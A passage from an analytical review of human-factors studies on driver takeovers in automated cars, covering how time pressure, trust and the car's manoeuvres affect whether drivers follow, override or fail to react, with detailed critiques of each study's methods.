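The progression is striking, but the first row is not strictly comparable with the rest. It comes from different people and averages over all three levels of accuracy, while the other rows are all at 90 per cent. The comparison among the three time limits is sounder, because the same drivers faced all of them.

Drivers could also take more than half a second to choose, because the clock started when the voice finished its recommendation and they could begin choosing while still listening. But they had only just learned which of the three tasks they were facing, which perhaps offset the extra time.

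Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers who lack time make "intuitive and deterministic choices", whereas drivers with time make rational ones. One driver said, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear." This driver seems to have stopped deliberating, but also to have trusted the car's judgement over their own.

### Cautious or obedient?

What hurried drivers actually did is harder to establish, because the paper contains several accounts of it.

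| Part of the paper | Collision task | Overtaking and route tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Drivers kept avoiding, whatever the car advised | Drivers made simple, risk-averse choices |
| Results of the timed experiment | Drivers followed the car more | Drivers chose the cautious option more |
| Case for the alerts | Drivers often avoided when advised not to | No separate account |
| Rule for triggering the alerts | No alert | Drivers tended to follow the car blindly |
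| Conclusion | Drivers avoided or simply followed | Drivers avoided or simply followed |

The results deserve the most weight, since they come from counted choices and statistical tests. In the collision task, drivers followed the car more at half a second than at 1.5 or 2.5 seconds. In the other two tasks, they became more cautious. These results are hard to reconcile with the introduction. A driver who always avoids agrees with the car on exactly half of the trials, because the car advises avoiding on half of them. If hurried drivers had moved towards constant avoidance, their rate of following should have moved towards half, but it rose instead. The rule for the alerts is also hard to reconcile with the results, because it attributes blind following to the two tasks in which drivers became more cautious.

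Hurry made drivers more compliant with the car's advice in the riskiest task, so the counted choices don't show that it made them trust themselves over the car in general. In the other two tasks, some drivers must have rejected advice to overtake or take the shorter road. This is weak evidence that they preferred their own judgement, because they couldn't see the traffic or congestion on which the advice depended and so had hardly any basis for a judgement. They may simply have had a safe answer ready. The voice never gave a reason for its advice, so the experiment cannot show whether an explanation would have changed anyone's mind.

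Time pressure can also increase people's reliance on a machine in slower tasks. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through a list of rules, with recommendations from an AI that scored 70 per cent on the same puzzles. In an experiment with 316 people, those who saw the AI's answer along with the puzzle accepted its wrong or second-best answers more often if a timer was running. The team's earlier experiment, with 159 people who alternated between timed and untimed blocks, found no reliable increase. The timers recommended a minute per puzzle, which is much longer than a driver has in an emergency takeover.

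Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found something similar among 28 pathology experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Time pressure did not make the experts more likely to abandon correct answers for wrong AI advice, but they gave the advice more weight in their estimates and made larger errors when they were wrong. Rosbach and colleagues note that one earlier study found more reliance on automation under time pressure and another found less. A driver's compliance at an intersection is therefore plausible, but no general rule predicts it.

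### Does quick mean intuitive?

A short response time is not enough to show that a decision is "intuitive", as the researchers call it. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) showed how easily such times mislead. They asked 25 people to make 70 choices between a selfish and a generous way of dividing money. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but most of the choices on offer made selfishness the more attractive option, and people choose quickly when one option is much better than the other. The difference disappeared when they compared choices in which the preference was equally strong, so it was not evidence that selfishness is instinctive. In another experiment, they changed the cost of being generous and could make generous choices faster than selfish ones, slower, or about the same.

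The Tsinghua experiments imposed time limits on the drivers, so the result does not depend on who happened to be quick. But Krajbich and colleagues accept that time pressure may strengthen a tendency people already have, and *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (2026) cites evidence that it can. If drivers already lean towards caution when overtaking, a half-second limit may just give them less time to reconsider.

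Better evidence of deliberation is whether drivers took the car's accuracy into account. They did when they had no time limit, but the timed experiment could not test this because the voice announced the same accuracy, 90 per cent, in every trial. We therefore don't know whether a driver with half a second would have treated a 60 per cent accurate car differently. Varying the accuracy would have been the most informative experiment Zhang and colleagues could have run on whether hurried drivers stop deliberating, and they would have needed to change only the announcement.

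*Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options in repeated economic choices* gives some support for a retreat to safety. People in the study increasingly chose the safe option as time pressure rose, even if they had become used to choosing the other one. But time pressure does not always make people cautious. Kirchler, Andersson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, gave about 1,700 people in Sweden, the United States and Austria a choice between a guaranteed sum and a gamble. Some had seven seconds to answer and others had to wait before answering. The hurried people gambled less when they stood to win money (61 per cent of choices against 67), but more when they stood to lose it (53 per cent against 46). Only one experiment included people with no time rule. They gambled with losses about as often as the hurried people,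 so the difference there came from the enforced wait.

Kirchler and colleagues also found more random error in hurried choices. Random error may also explain some of the Tsinghua shortfall, because people with half a second to press one of two keys will sometimes press the wrong one, and each slip counts as a loss of decision quality. On the survey's ratings, drivers who pressed keys at random would fall about 62 per cent short of the optimum across the three tasks. The actual drivers did not do much better, falling 48.8 per cent short. But random pressing cannot explain the whole shortfall, because it would lower the rate of following towards half, and in the collision task that rate rose.

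### More following, wider gap

When the car is 90 per cent accurate, following its advice is the better choice in the collision task, whatever that advice is. Hurried drivers followed it more, so they should have come closer to the optimum. But Zhang and colleagues report that time affected gain in all three tasks and that drivers fell short of the optimum when they had little time.

One possible explanation is that hurried drivers ignored different recommendations. At 90 per cent accuracy, avoiding when the car advises "do not avoid" lowers the expected value by only 1.3 points, while failing to avoid when it advises "avoid" lowers it by 8.3. Hurried drivers could therefore have followed the car more often overall and still done worse, if they made many fewer small mistakes but a few more large ones. This is unlikely, because to fall 48.8 per cent short in this way, they would have had to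 ignore about four in ten recommendations to avoid, and nothing in the paper's account of their behaviour resembles that.

The more likely explanation lies in the design. The voice told drivers that the system was 90 per cent accurate, but for each recommendation the researchers scheduled one trial in which it proved correct and one in which it proved wrong. The car was really right half the time. Drivers never saw an outcome, so they had no way to find this out. If the researchers kept to their printed formula, with *p* at 0.9, this deception would not affect the drivers' scores. If they scored the choices by what turned out to be true, it would affect them a great deal:

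| Strategy in the collision task | Shortfall by the formula | Shortfall if scored by outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the car | 0% | 68% |
| Always avoid | 18% | 18% |

(Both columns measure the shortfall against the optimum for a car that is right 90 per cent of the time.)

If the scores depend on outcomes, a driver who switches from avoiding to following scores much lower, which would resolve the puzzle. Outcomes do seem to have entered the scores. Zhang and colleagues report a very strong correlation, 0.85, between drivers' gain and how often their decisions were correct. By the printed formula, gain in this experiment depends only on which recommendations a driver follows, and following was correct exactly half the time. Gain and correctness should therefore have been almost unrelated, unless the frozen picture somehow gave the answer away.

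If so, the gap widened partly because drivers trusted a number that the experimenters had made false. It would be unfair to call that irrational, since following the car is the optimal choice for a driver who hears "90 per cent".

The two suspicious overtaking ratings may also have been printed in the wrong order. By the formula, a driver who stays behind when the car advises overtaking loses 5.7 points if the printed order is right, but only 2.4 if the two ratings were swapped. Drivers became more cautious in that task under time pressure, so the printed ratings could make their caution look more than twice as harmful as it was. At 60 per cent accuracy, the best strategy is always to overtake, whatever the car advises, if the printed order is right, and never to overtake if it is wrong.

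### The 3.5-second line

The abstract puts the boundary between rational and intuitive choice at 3.5 seconds. That number would be useful for designing takeover requests, but no experiment tested it. It is the average time drivers took when they had no limit, and the standard deviation was 0.89 seconds, so many of those choices took more than 3.5 seconds and many took less. Drivers had either 2.5 seconds or unlimited time. The shortfall may level off at three seconds or at five, or it may decline smoothly without any boundary.

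Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about what the 3.5 seconds cover. In one passage they time the decision from the end of the spoken advice, and in another from the start of the takeover request, which would include the speaking time. If the second is correct, the drivers thought for less than 3.5 seconds, and the timed experiment, which counted from the end of the advice, was less severe by comparison than it appears.

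Any such figure would also leave out most of what a takeover involves. Drivers answered with a keyboard, so they did not have to find the wheel, move a foot or steer. They had nothing else to do while the car drove. The picture stood still while they thought, so the car travelled no further as they decided, and nothing they pressed could interfere with a car already braking or swerving. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the physical sensations and fear of real driving would make choices worse, but real driving might equally make drivers more careful, because a crash could hurt them.

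The keyboard introduced a subtler problem, because A always meant the bolder action (not avoiding, overtaking, taking the short route) and D always meant the more conservative one. A hurried driver who habitually pressed D would look cautious in every task without having thought about risk. Swapping the keys for half of the drivers would have distinguished a preference for safety from a habit of pressing one key.

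The measure also scores drivers' choices using average ratings from the 315 people in the survey, not the drivers' own. Individual ratings varied a good deal, with standard deviations of around two points on most items. A driver who dreads collisions more than average, and chooses accordingly, will therefore score as a worse decision maker than one whose preferences match the survey average.

### Beeps for likely mistakes

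If a car could detect when its driver was about to choose badly, it could sound an alert only then. Zhang and colleagues tried this with eight people from the university campus, whose average age was about 24. The alert was three short, high-pitched beeps just before the car's recommendation. Each person did 12 trials with an alert only when a mistake was likely, 12 with an alert every time and 12 with silence instead. The time limits, tasks and levels of accuracy varied at random.

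| Alerts | Gain as a share of the optimum |
|---|---|
| Only when a poor choice was likely | 79.0% |
| Every time | 40.5% |
| Never | 29.0% |

The difference is large, and the idea has some appeal. A driver who hears beeps all the time learns to ignore them, as one participant remarked. Another said that the beeps made them think more and react faster.

Eight people are too few to support a firm conclusion, however, and some of the results are odd. Drivers without alerts reached only 29 per cent of the optimum. They should have performed about as well as drivers in the timed experiment, who faced the same tasks and limits and reached 51 per cent even at half a second. Selective alerts also produced nearly twice the gain of constant alerts, although the share of correct decisions was only 4.3 per cent higher. The computer drew the 96 trials for each kind of alert at random, so one condition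 may well have had easier problems than another. The researchers report no statistical test of the difference.

The alerts also did not respond to what the driver was doing. They were based on a prediction about the average driver, and sounded whenever the limit was 0.5 or 1.5 seconds and the task was overtaking or route selection, because drivers in the earlier experiment had fallen short in those cases. This rule does not fit well with the researchers' own reasoning, which called for alerts where time was short and where much was at stake. They rated the collision task as having the highest stakes, but the selective alert never sounded in that task. In the introduction they describe alerts with three levels of urgency, matched to the size of the expected mistake, but the trial used only one kind of beep.

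A second trial, with four people, added a flashing display. Drivers reached 79.4 per cent of the optimum when sound and display together marked the urgent cases and sound alone marked the less urgent ones. They reached 35.0 per cent with no alert and 49.3 per cent with the display alone. A fourth arrangement gave 70.1 per cent, but Zhang and colleagues describe it once as sound and display together and once as sound only, so it cannot be used to judge whether the display helped. They rightly call these results preliminary. The two trials justify a proper experiment, but they don't provide an estimate of how much such alerts would help.

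Other researchers have varied the warning according to the situation instead of the expected mistake. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) proposes longer time budgets and a display in the driver's line of sight for harmless takeovers in complicated surroundings, and shorter budgets with a lower display for hazards in simple surroundings. A car could apply this rule using its map and sensors. To predict a poor choice, it would also need to know what the driver values, how much the driver trusts the car, and how accurate the car is at that moment. Its accuracy may be hardest to know in the situations that lead to an emergency takeover.

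Zhang and colleagues also suggest that if the car can predict that the driver will follow its recommendation, it might act without asking. This makes sense for a driver who always follows the recommendation, because asking adds half a second and no information. But not asking has a drawback if the car is less accurate than assumed. At 60 per cent accuracy, judging by the survey's own ratings, it is worth asking a driver who would choose to avoid even when the car advises against it.

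## Taking control from a car that is already avoiding the hazard

The Tsinghua drivers had only spoken advice to accept or reject. A driver who takes control while the car is already braking or swerving is rejecting a manoeuvre in progress. If hurried drivers prefer their own choice to the car's, they should take control this way often.

### A box on the test track

*Do you trust me?* (2023), a study by Virginia Tech and Ford researchers, tested 36 drivers aged 30 to 75. The researchers had no access to a Level 3 car, so they used a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which a person secretly plays the part of the driving system. An experimenter in the back of a Ford Edge steered with a second wheel while cruise control managed the speed. The drivers knew this person had controls, but the researchers had described the experimenter as a backup who could step in for safety or "augment the automation if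 needed".

Each driver first spent about two hours on public roads, with 20 changes between manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3. The session then moved to a closed track, where the car followed a lead vehicle at about 45 mph (20 metres per second). About 78 metres before a cardboard box, one vehicle braked and the other swerved. If the lead vehicle swerved, the car braked and stopped some 9 metres short of the box. If the lead vehicle braked, the car swerved round the box and stopped in the left lane.

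The researchers planned both manoeuvres at about 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity. That is firm, but far below the level of hard braking on a dry road, which reaches about 0.8 g.

Only two drivers took control, one while the car was braking and one while it was swerving, and both did so safely. The driver in the braking car reached for the wheel after 1.7 seconds, pressed the brake after 3.0, and steered round the box, perhaps copying the lead vehicle. The other driver moved a foot towards the brake within 0.2 seconds but did not press it until 2.3 seconds, and then followed much the same path as the car would have taken. The first foot movement looks like a reflex, but the decision to take over came two seconds later.

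Most of the other drivers did not get ready to intervene. Video of 34 drivers showed only 11 reaching for the wheel or the brake. Just before the manoeuvre, 22 of the 34 were looking ahead, including the two who intervened.

The researchers conclude that most drivers trusted the car, but never asked them about trust. Drivers may also have done nothing because they were surprised or left the problem to the person in the back seat. Some drivers do nothing even when the car has failed to detect the obstacle, so inaction is weak evidence of trust. With only 36 drivers, two overrides are compatible with a true override rate anywhere between about 1 and 19 per cent.

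### More overrides in simulators

Becker, Brandenburg and Thüring (2022) studied much harsher braking in two simulator experiments with 100 participants in total, reported in *Driver-initiated take-overs during critical braking maneuvers in automated driving*. The car braked because another vehicle had cut in. According to the summary in *Do you trust me?*, drivers took control between 15.7 and 25.5 per cent of the time.

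Becker and colleagues had first given the drivers either more reliable or less reliable automation, to raise or lower their trust. Drivers were more likely to take over if they trusted the automation less or if their car was closer to the vehicle in front. Because the researchers controlled both factors, this is good evidence that distrust causes overrides. The effect of distance is harder to interpret, because a shorter gap leaves less time, as the claim about hurried drivers requires, but also makes the situation more dangerous.

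*Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) reports far more overriding in an experiment with Klaus Bengler at the Technical University of Munich. A minimal risk manoeuvre brings the car to a safe standstill when it cannot continue its trip. The 56 participants (average age 26) worked on a tablet while the simulated car drove at 80 km/h in the right lane of a three-lane motorway. Nine seconds before the car would have reached a stranded vehicle, the participants heard two beeps and a voice announcing either a stop in the lane or an evasive manoeuvre to the right, which ended in a stop on the hard shoulder. The manoeuvre began after the announcement, which took about three seconds. Each participant experienced both manoeuvres.

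Half of the participants could take control normally, and 71 per cent of them overrode the car at least once. For the other half, the pedals did nothing and the steering wheel turned only against strong resistance, but 57 per cent of them forced the car onto a different path at least once. Almost everyone who intervened passed the stranded vehicle on the left.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast with the test track, because the Munich participants had two chances to override the car and the Virginia drivers had one. Counted by manoeuvre, the Munich participants overrode the car 48 times out of 112, or 43 per cent, which is still far more often than the two in 36 on the test track.

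Time pressure does not seem to be the main reason. In an earlier survey, Karakaya had shown 49 people videos of similar manoeuvres on a laptop. For a car in the right lane, 25 judged moving left safest, 18 preferred moving right, and only six chose stopping in the lane. Their preferences differed from the car's plan even though they had no collision to avoid.

The reasons participants gave in the simulator experiment fit this explanation. Of the reasons for overriding the car, 67 per cent were disagreement with its manoeuvre, 13 per cent were distrust of the automation, and 13 per cent were lack of time. Lack of time made up a larger share, 28 per cent, of the reasons for leaving the car alone. People cannot always say accurately why they acted, but these answers suggest that time pressure prevents some overrides that drivers would otherwise attempt.

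In a later experiment, 36 participants had about 3.5 seconds longer to take over than those in the first. About 73 per cent intervened at least once, compared with 64 per cent across both groups in the first experiment. The two experiments used different simulators and displays, so the increase means little, but there is no sign that extra time made drivers more willing to accept the car's plan.

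### When an override does harm

None of the participants in the first Munich experiment hit the stranded vehicle, but four collided with traffic approaching from behind in the middle lane, and five more had dangerous moments. About one override in twelve ended in a collision. Three of the four collisions involved participants whose pedals were disabled, so they could steer into the next lane but couldn't speed up or brake there. Disabling some of a driver's controls may be worse than leaving them all working.

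The simulated car made no mistakes, and participants who did nothing always came to a safe stop. The cars in the other experiments could also handle their manoeuvres without help. Under these conditions, overriding the car can do harm but can hardly prevent a crash. Real systems are sometimes wrong, and whether overriding them is worthwhile depends on how often they are wrong, as with the 79 per cent threshold calculated from the Tsinghua survey.

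A driver may have good reason to reject the car's plan even when the car is working as designed. Karakaya also asked 35 people to drive manually behind or beside automated cars that met an obstacle. They coped best when the automated car stopped on the hard shoulder, less well when it swerved left, and worst when it stopped in its lane. The swerve imitated what drivers had done when they overrode the system. Those drivers had therefore chosen a better manoeuvre for the surrounding traffic than stopping in the lane, provided they checked the middle lane first.

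Letting the car stop also postpones part of the danger. Most participants who did this then pulled out from a standstill into the middle lane, where traffic was moving at 108 km/h. A driver who pulled out at 80 km/h was only 28 km/h slower than that traffic. However, a stationary driver can wait for a gap.

The 2023 follow-up tested a head-up display that marked occupied lanes and recommended an action. The display did not reduce the number of drivers who took control, but it changed what they did. When the middle lane was occupied, the share who went left fell from 70 to 21 per cent. The decision to take control is thus partly separate from the choice of manoeuvre, which seems easier to improve.

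*What happens when drivers of automated vehicles take over control* (Roche, Becker and Thüring, 2022) studied overrides in more severe conditions. Sixty people in a simulator went through eight double lane changes round obstacles, and a sound told them to take over while the car was steering. They recognised which situations were more dangerous and responded very quickly, but they braked and steered more than they needed to, which made them more likely to leave the lane or collide. *Do you trust me?* describes an earlier experiment by Roche's group in which drivers who took over during critical braking similarly braked too hard or changed lanes unnecessarily.

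These drivers had to take over when they heard the sound, so their behaviour doesn't show how often people would choose to. They may also have been less prepared than drivers who decide for themselves. Still, their difficulties help explain why the two overrides in Virginia were harmless. Braking and steering share the tyres' limited grip. At 0.3 g, a clumsy movement leaves plenty of grip to spare, but in a violent swerve the same movement can send the car out of its lane. Becker and colleagues also found more collisions when the braking used more of the available grip.

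### Experts who took over

In *What Makes Conditional Automation Drivers Decide to Intervene?*, Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) tested 23 researchers from the Japan Automobile Research Institute in a driving simulator. All had at least three years' experience in automotive engineering, human factors, psychology or a related field. The simulated Level 3 car drove down a residential street at up to 40 km/h and met a stopped vehicle in its lane. If the opposite lane was clear, the car slowed and overtook. Otherwise it stopped and waited for a gap.

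The car handled every situation correctly, but the researchers did not tell the participants that it could. They said only that the car would never ask for help and that participants could step in if they felt unsafe or disagreed with its actions. The participants overrode the car in 57 of 276 overtakings.

| Oncoming traffic | Overtakings | Overrides | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 8 | 9% |
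| Near | 92 | 15 | 16% |
| Far away | 92 | 34 | 37% |

Participants intervened most when the right course was debatable. When oncoming cars were close together, everyone could see that the self-driving car had to wait. It also waited when an oncoming car was far away, although a human driver might have gone. Some participants said they doubted that the system had detected the distant car.

Muslim and colleagues conclude that participants took over because the car's driving felt unsafe to them, not because they wanted to carry out manoeuvres that the system considered unsafe. This is probably true of many overrides, but it does not fit all of the evidence. Participants also complained that the car was slow, and they completed the overtaking significantly faster than it did only when the oncoming vehicle was far away. Some may have taken over because they saw a gap that they would normally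 use.

The number of overrides also understates how often the experts disagreed with the car, because on another 108 occasions they wanted to intervene but held back. Yet their average trust in automated vehicles rose from 3.69 before the session to 4.56 after it, so a driver can override a car several times and still come to trust it more.

Driving assessors behaved similarly in real traffic. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight Dutch assessors, who train examiner candidates, in the back of a Renault Espace with a dummy steering wheel and a live view of the road. A professional driver in front imitated a Level 3 system in traffic jams while the assessors thought aloud. The assessors took control 43 times without a request, about once every 13 or 14 minutes. Many did so for the sake of the traffic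 around them, because the car had left a large gap or was moving too slowly. One explained, "otherwise you don't flow well with the other traffic."

Nobody was seconds from a collision in these cases, and some experimenters deliberately let awkward situations develop, which raised the count. Thinking aloud may have made the assessors more analytical than usual. But both groups of experts had time to deliberate and still overrode the car, so an override is not a reliable sign that a driver acted on instinct.

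### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Setting | What the car was doing | Share of manoeuvres overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do you trust me?* | Test track | Braking or swerving for a box | 6% |
| Becker and colleagues | Simulator | Braking hard for a vehicle cutting in | 16–26% |
| Muslim and colleagues | Simulator | Overtaking a stopped vehicle | 21% |
| Karakaya | Simulator | Stopping in the lane or on the shoulder | 43% |

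The Virginia researchers attribute their low rate mainly to the mildness of the manoeuvre. They report that the car was an average of 1.5 seconds from the box when it began to act, compared with 0.05 to 0.31 seconds in the Becker experiments. The distances they give imply an even milder manoeuvre, because a car travelling at 20 metres per second takes almost four seconds to cover 78 metres.

Severity cannot explain the Munich result, though. Those participants had nine seconds and the car braked gently, yet they overrode it most often. They heard the plan before the car carried it out, so they had time to disagree with it and act. The left lane was also an obvious alternative. In Virginia, the car responded as soon as the box appeared. Stopping also had little downside for the Virginia drivers because the track was otherwise empty, whereas the Munich participants would have stopped on a busy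 motorway.

Prior experience probably matters too. The Virginia drivers had spent two hours with a car that worked, and Becker and colleagues showed that drivers override automation less after it has worked reliably. Instructions could have a similar effect. The Japanese experts knew they could intervene whenever they disagreed, while the Virginia drivers had heard somebody else could take control if necessary. The Virginia drivers were also much older than the Munich participants (54 on average, against 26), although nobody tested whether age made a difference.

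People may override the car more readily in a simulator because a mistake there hurts nobody. The Dutch assessors took over often on real roads, but they risked little because a professional stayed at the real controls when they pressed their buttons. Becker and colleagues varied trust and the severity of the braking, but the other explanations remain guesses. To find out how much realism matters, an experimenter would have to stage the same manoeuvre with the same instructions in a simulator and on a track.

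The experiments suggest that drivers often override the car when they distrust it, or when they have a few seconds to notice that they would do something else. They rarely did so when they had come to trust the car somewhat and it made a sudden, moderate and obviously useful manoeuvre.

### What people say they would do

The University of Minnesota's *Trust vs. takeover* (2026) surveyed 271 licensed drivers, who watched simulated videos of a Level 3 car at several kinds of rural intersection. One was the J-turn, where a driver from a side road turns with the traffic and makes a U-turn further on instead of crossing a fast highway. After each video, participants said whether they would have taken control.

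Their attitudes and experience predicted their answers better than the road's design did. People in cities and people who already used adaptive cruise control or lane assistance trusted the car more. People who thought J-turns were effective were more willing to let the car drive through one. Nichole Morris, who directs the laboratory, concludes that trust is "an internal mindset". That may be too strong, because Becker and colleagues changed drivers' trust within a single experiment by changing how reliable the automation was. The videos showed ordinary driving, so we can't infer much from the answers about what the same people would do in an emergency. Morris's team plans to measure real takeovers in a simulator.

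Ju and Kim (2024), in *Willingness to take responsibility*, gave 500 university students in South Korea a dilemma, half by video and half in writing. A Level 3 car approaches a fork at 100 km/h and cannot stop. One road leads over a cliff, which will kill the driver, and pedestrians block the other. The car announces which way it will go, and the driver can leave the choice to the car, take over and go left, or take over and go right.

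When the car was heading for the cliff, 88.2 per cent said they would take over, compared with 59.4 per cent when it was heading for the pedestrians. Some of these people wanted control only to follow the road the car had already chosen. The numbers below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Participant's choice | Car heading for the cliff | Car heading for the pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
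| Leave it to the car | 59 | 203 |
| Take over and change course | 239 | 191 |
| Take over and keep the car's course | 202 | 106 |

If an override means rejecting the car's choice, the gap between the two situations is much smaller than in the headline figures; 48 per cent of participants would change course in one and 38 per cent in the other. Two-thirds of the difference in takeovers comes from people who agreed with the car's course but wanted to steer it themselves. They seem to have valued being in control more than getting a different result. Ju and Kim suggest that people are more willing to leave the decision to the car when they themselves are safe, because this spares them responsibility for harming others.

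The car's plan also influenced which outcome people accepted. When the car was heading for the cliff, 261 participants chose an option that ended there, but only 191 chose the cliff when the car was heading for the pedestrians. At least 70 people therefore changed their answer about who would die based on the car's plan. Even with no time limit, many people tended to go along with that plan.

Ju and Kim acknowledge that real behaviour will differ. Their participants knew who would die on each road, which no driver could know. They could take as long as they liked to answer, did not have to steer, and risked nothing by saying they would sacrifice themselves. Every participant also considered the cliff before the pedestrians, so their first answer may have affected their second.

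In the Munich video survey, 88 per cent of people thought some other manoeuvre safer than stopping in the lane. In the simulator study, 45 per cent of participants overrode the car when it stopped in its lane. These figures give only a rough idea of the gap between preference and action, because the groups were different and people who prefer another manoeuvre may not intend to take control. But even drivers who want to take control must notice the car's plan, put down the tablet and act in time. Among those who left the car alone, the most common reason was absorption in the tablet task (32 per cent). Surveys about takeovers will probably overestimate how often people act.

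### Did drivers misunderstand the car?

The third part of the claim is that hurried drivers prefer their own choice because they do not understand why the car acts as it does. The Virginia researchers did not measure understanding. Becker and colleagues manipulated trust instead, and a driver can trust or distrust a car regardless of how well they understand it.

Karakaya came closer to measuring understanding. Before the main drive, participants took a short quiz on the car's signals, and the experimenter corrected any wrong answers, so they knew what the announcements meant. The stranded vehicle also made the reason for the manoeuvre fairly plain. Most of those who overrode the car said they disagreed with what it was doing. Explaining the signals better would not have removed that disagreement, but participants might have accepted a stop more readily if they had known why the car was stopping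 instead of overtaking.

The experts in Muslim and colleagues' study said they had expected the car to overtake in 83 per cent of cases. Most of those who intervened, or wanted to, had also expected it, so surprise at the manoeuvre was not the main reason they wanted control. They were less sure what the car had perceived, and complained that its display sometimes failed to show oncoming vehicles. This is the best evidence in these studies that a gap in understanding contributes to overrides, but the researchers did not test this by varying the display.

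The Dutch assessors often did not know why the car had requested a takeover. They looked for a cause, but usually complied even if they found none. One saw no reason for a request in a slow queue but took over anyway, remarking that "it had to be taken over, so fine." Another, who also did not understand the request, went "automatically" for the buttons when the screen turned red.

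## Watching the obstacle and doing nothing

Most drivers in the Virginia experiment sat still, and they were safe because the car avoided a cardboard box on its own. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) ran three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for 30 minutes and then failed to respond to an object in its lane. They report that 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the object.

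In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later timed each driver's actions from the video. Their 76 drivers are the participants in the second and third experiments, so the two papers describe the same 21 crashes and count as one result. The crash rate was 28 per cent, but with so few drivers the true rate could plausibly be between about 19 and 39 per cent.

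### Thirty smooth minutes

This was another Wizard-of-Oz study, using a Volvo XC90 on a rural-road test track near Gothenburg. The car followed a second, robot-controlled XC90 at up to 70 km/h, and there was no other traffic.

Sixteen drivers had read instructions and the other 60 had received classroom training. The researchers told them to supervise the car continuously and to intervene whenever necessary. They also gave examples of things the car could not handle, including objects in the lane. Drivers who looked away for too long or too often got a reminder to watch the road.

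After half an hour, the two cars came round a curve and over a crest. A garbage bag or a stationary balloon car was in the lane, about 11 seconds ahead. The lead vehicle soon blocked the view, then pulled aside when the object was about three seconds, or 60 metres, away. The test car neither braked nor sounded a warning. At 70 km/h, hard braking at 8 metres per second squared takes 24 metres. A driver who had done nothing until then therefore still had almost two seconds to start braking, and could also steer round the object.

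Pipkorn (2020) notes in *The automation effect* that such scenes were difficult for the assisted driving systems then on sale, and that they are common in everyday traffic but still rare enough to surprise drivers. Pipkorn and colleagues call this a system limitation and use "silent failure" only for a system that is not working as intended.

### Eyes on the object

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road for the last two seconds. Once the object came into view, the drivers who crashed watched the road about as much as those who did not. Just before the crest, the drivers who crashed had watched it less (about 70 per cent of the time, against 86). Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis of the preceding half-hour, which found that 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead.

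Seven of the 21 drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, ten never steered, and none braked. All 55 drivers who avoided the object steered, and six of them also braked.

| Object | Rule on hands | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon car | None | 15 | 3 |
| Balloon car | Keep hands on the wheel | 15 | 5 |
| Garbage bag | None | 31 | 9 |
| Garbage bag | Keep hands on the wheel | 15 | 4 |

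Drivers hit the balloon car about as often as the garbage bag (27 per cent against 28), even though a driver might reasonably decide to run over a bag. The published percentages imply that seven of the eight drivers who hit the car started to steer too late, while nine of the thirteen who hit the bag never steered. A few of those nine may have judged the bag harmless.

The participants all worked for Volvo Cars, though not on automated driving, according to *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022). They may have trusted a Volvo more than other people would. They also knew they were in an experiment, with a test leader in the car, and may have assumed nobody would let them hit anything dangerous.

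### Trust and timing

After the event, drivers rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle it. Pipkorn and colleagues classed 46 as high-trust, 26 as low-trust and four as in between. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group.

| Median time before reaching the object | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| First visible surprise | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| Hands on the wheel (drivers not already holding it) | 2.4 s | 1.2 s |
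| Start of steering | 1.9 s | 1.1 s |

The first row shows when a driver's face, gaze or posture indicated that they had noticed something unexpected. These times are approximate because one person coded them from the video. They hardly differed between the two groups, but the high-trust drivers steered 0.8 seconds later than the other group. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 16 metres in that time. By the time the typical high-trust driver began to steer, it was too late to stop by braking.

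Because the drivers gave their ratings after the event, a driver who had just crashed without acting may have reported high trust to explain the failure to act. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association. They also cite an experiment by Körber, Baseler and Bengler, who manipulated trust and found more collisions when it was high. That result and the Becker experiments, in which less reliable automation led to more overrides, make it likely that trust delays drivers.

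Twenty-five of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object, and they took the wheel and steered at about the same times as the low-trust drivers. They seem to have shown surprise earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, but the difference did not meet the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance.

### How an expectation delays action

Ninety-five per cent of the drivers who crashed said afterwards that, despite the instructions, they had expected the car to act. Most of the drivers who avoided the object had been unsure or had not expected the car to act.

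Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain continually predicts sensory input and responds to any mismatch. During half an hour without mistakes, the driver comes to expect that the car will handle whatever happens. When the object appears, the driver sees it and assumes that the car will brake or steer round it. As the car gets closer, the object's image expands, which is called looming. A driver who is waiting for the car to act tolerates more looming before responding than someone driving manually would. The driver may not recognise the mistake until there is no time to correct it.

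A simplified version of the idea is that a driver acts once

Σ *k* × (*L* − *P*) ≥ *A*

where *L* is the looming the driver sees at each moment, *P* the looming the driver expects, *k* the weight the driver gives to the difference, and *A* the amount of evidence needed for action. Trust in the car raises *P*. Long, passive supervision might also lower *k*, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Pipkorn and colleagues add that some drivers may have stopped predicting the car's moment-to-moment movement altogether. These drivers would have had to start again before they could notice a mismatch, which would fit the low attention many of them had paid to the road.

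Looming increases with the inverse square of distance. It grows about eightfold between 60 metres and 21 metres, the distance at which the typical high-trust driver began to steer, so drivers get most of the evidence when they have little time left to use it. A narrow bag also looms more slowly than a car, which may be why most of the drivers who hit the bag never steered.

### Did they freeze?

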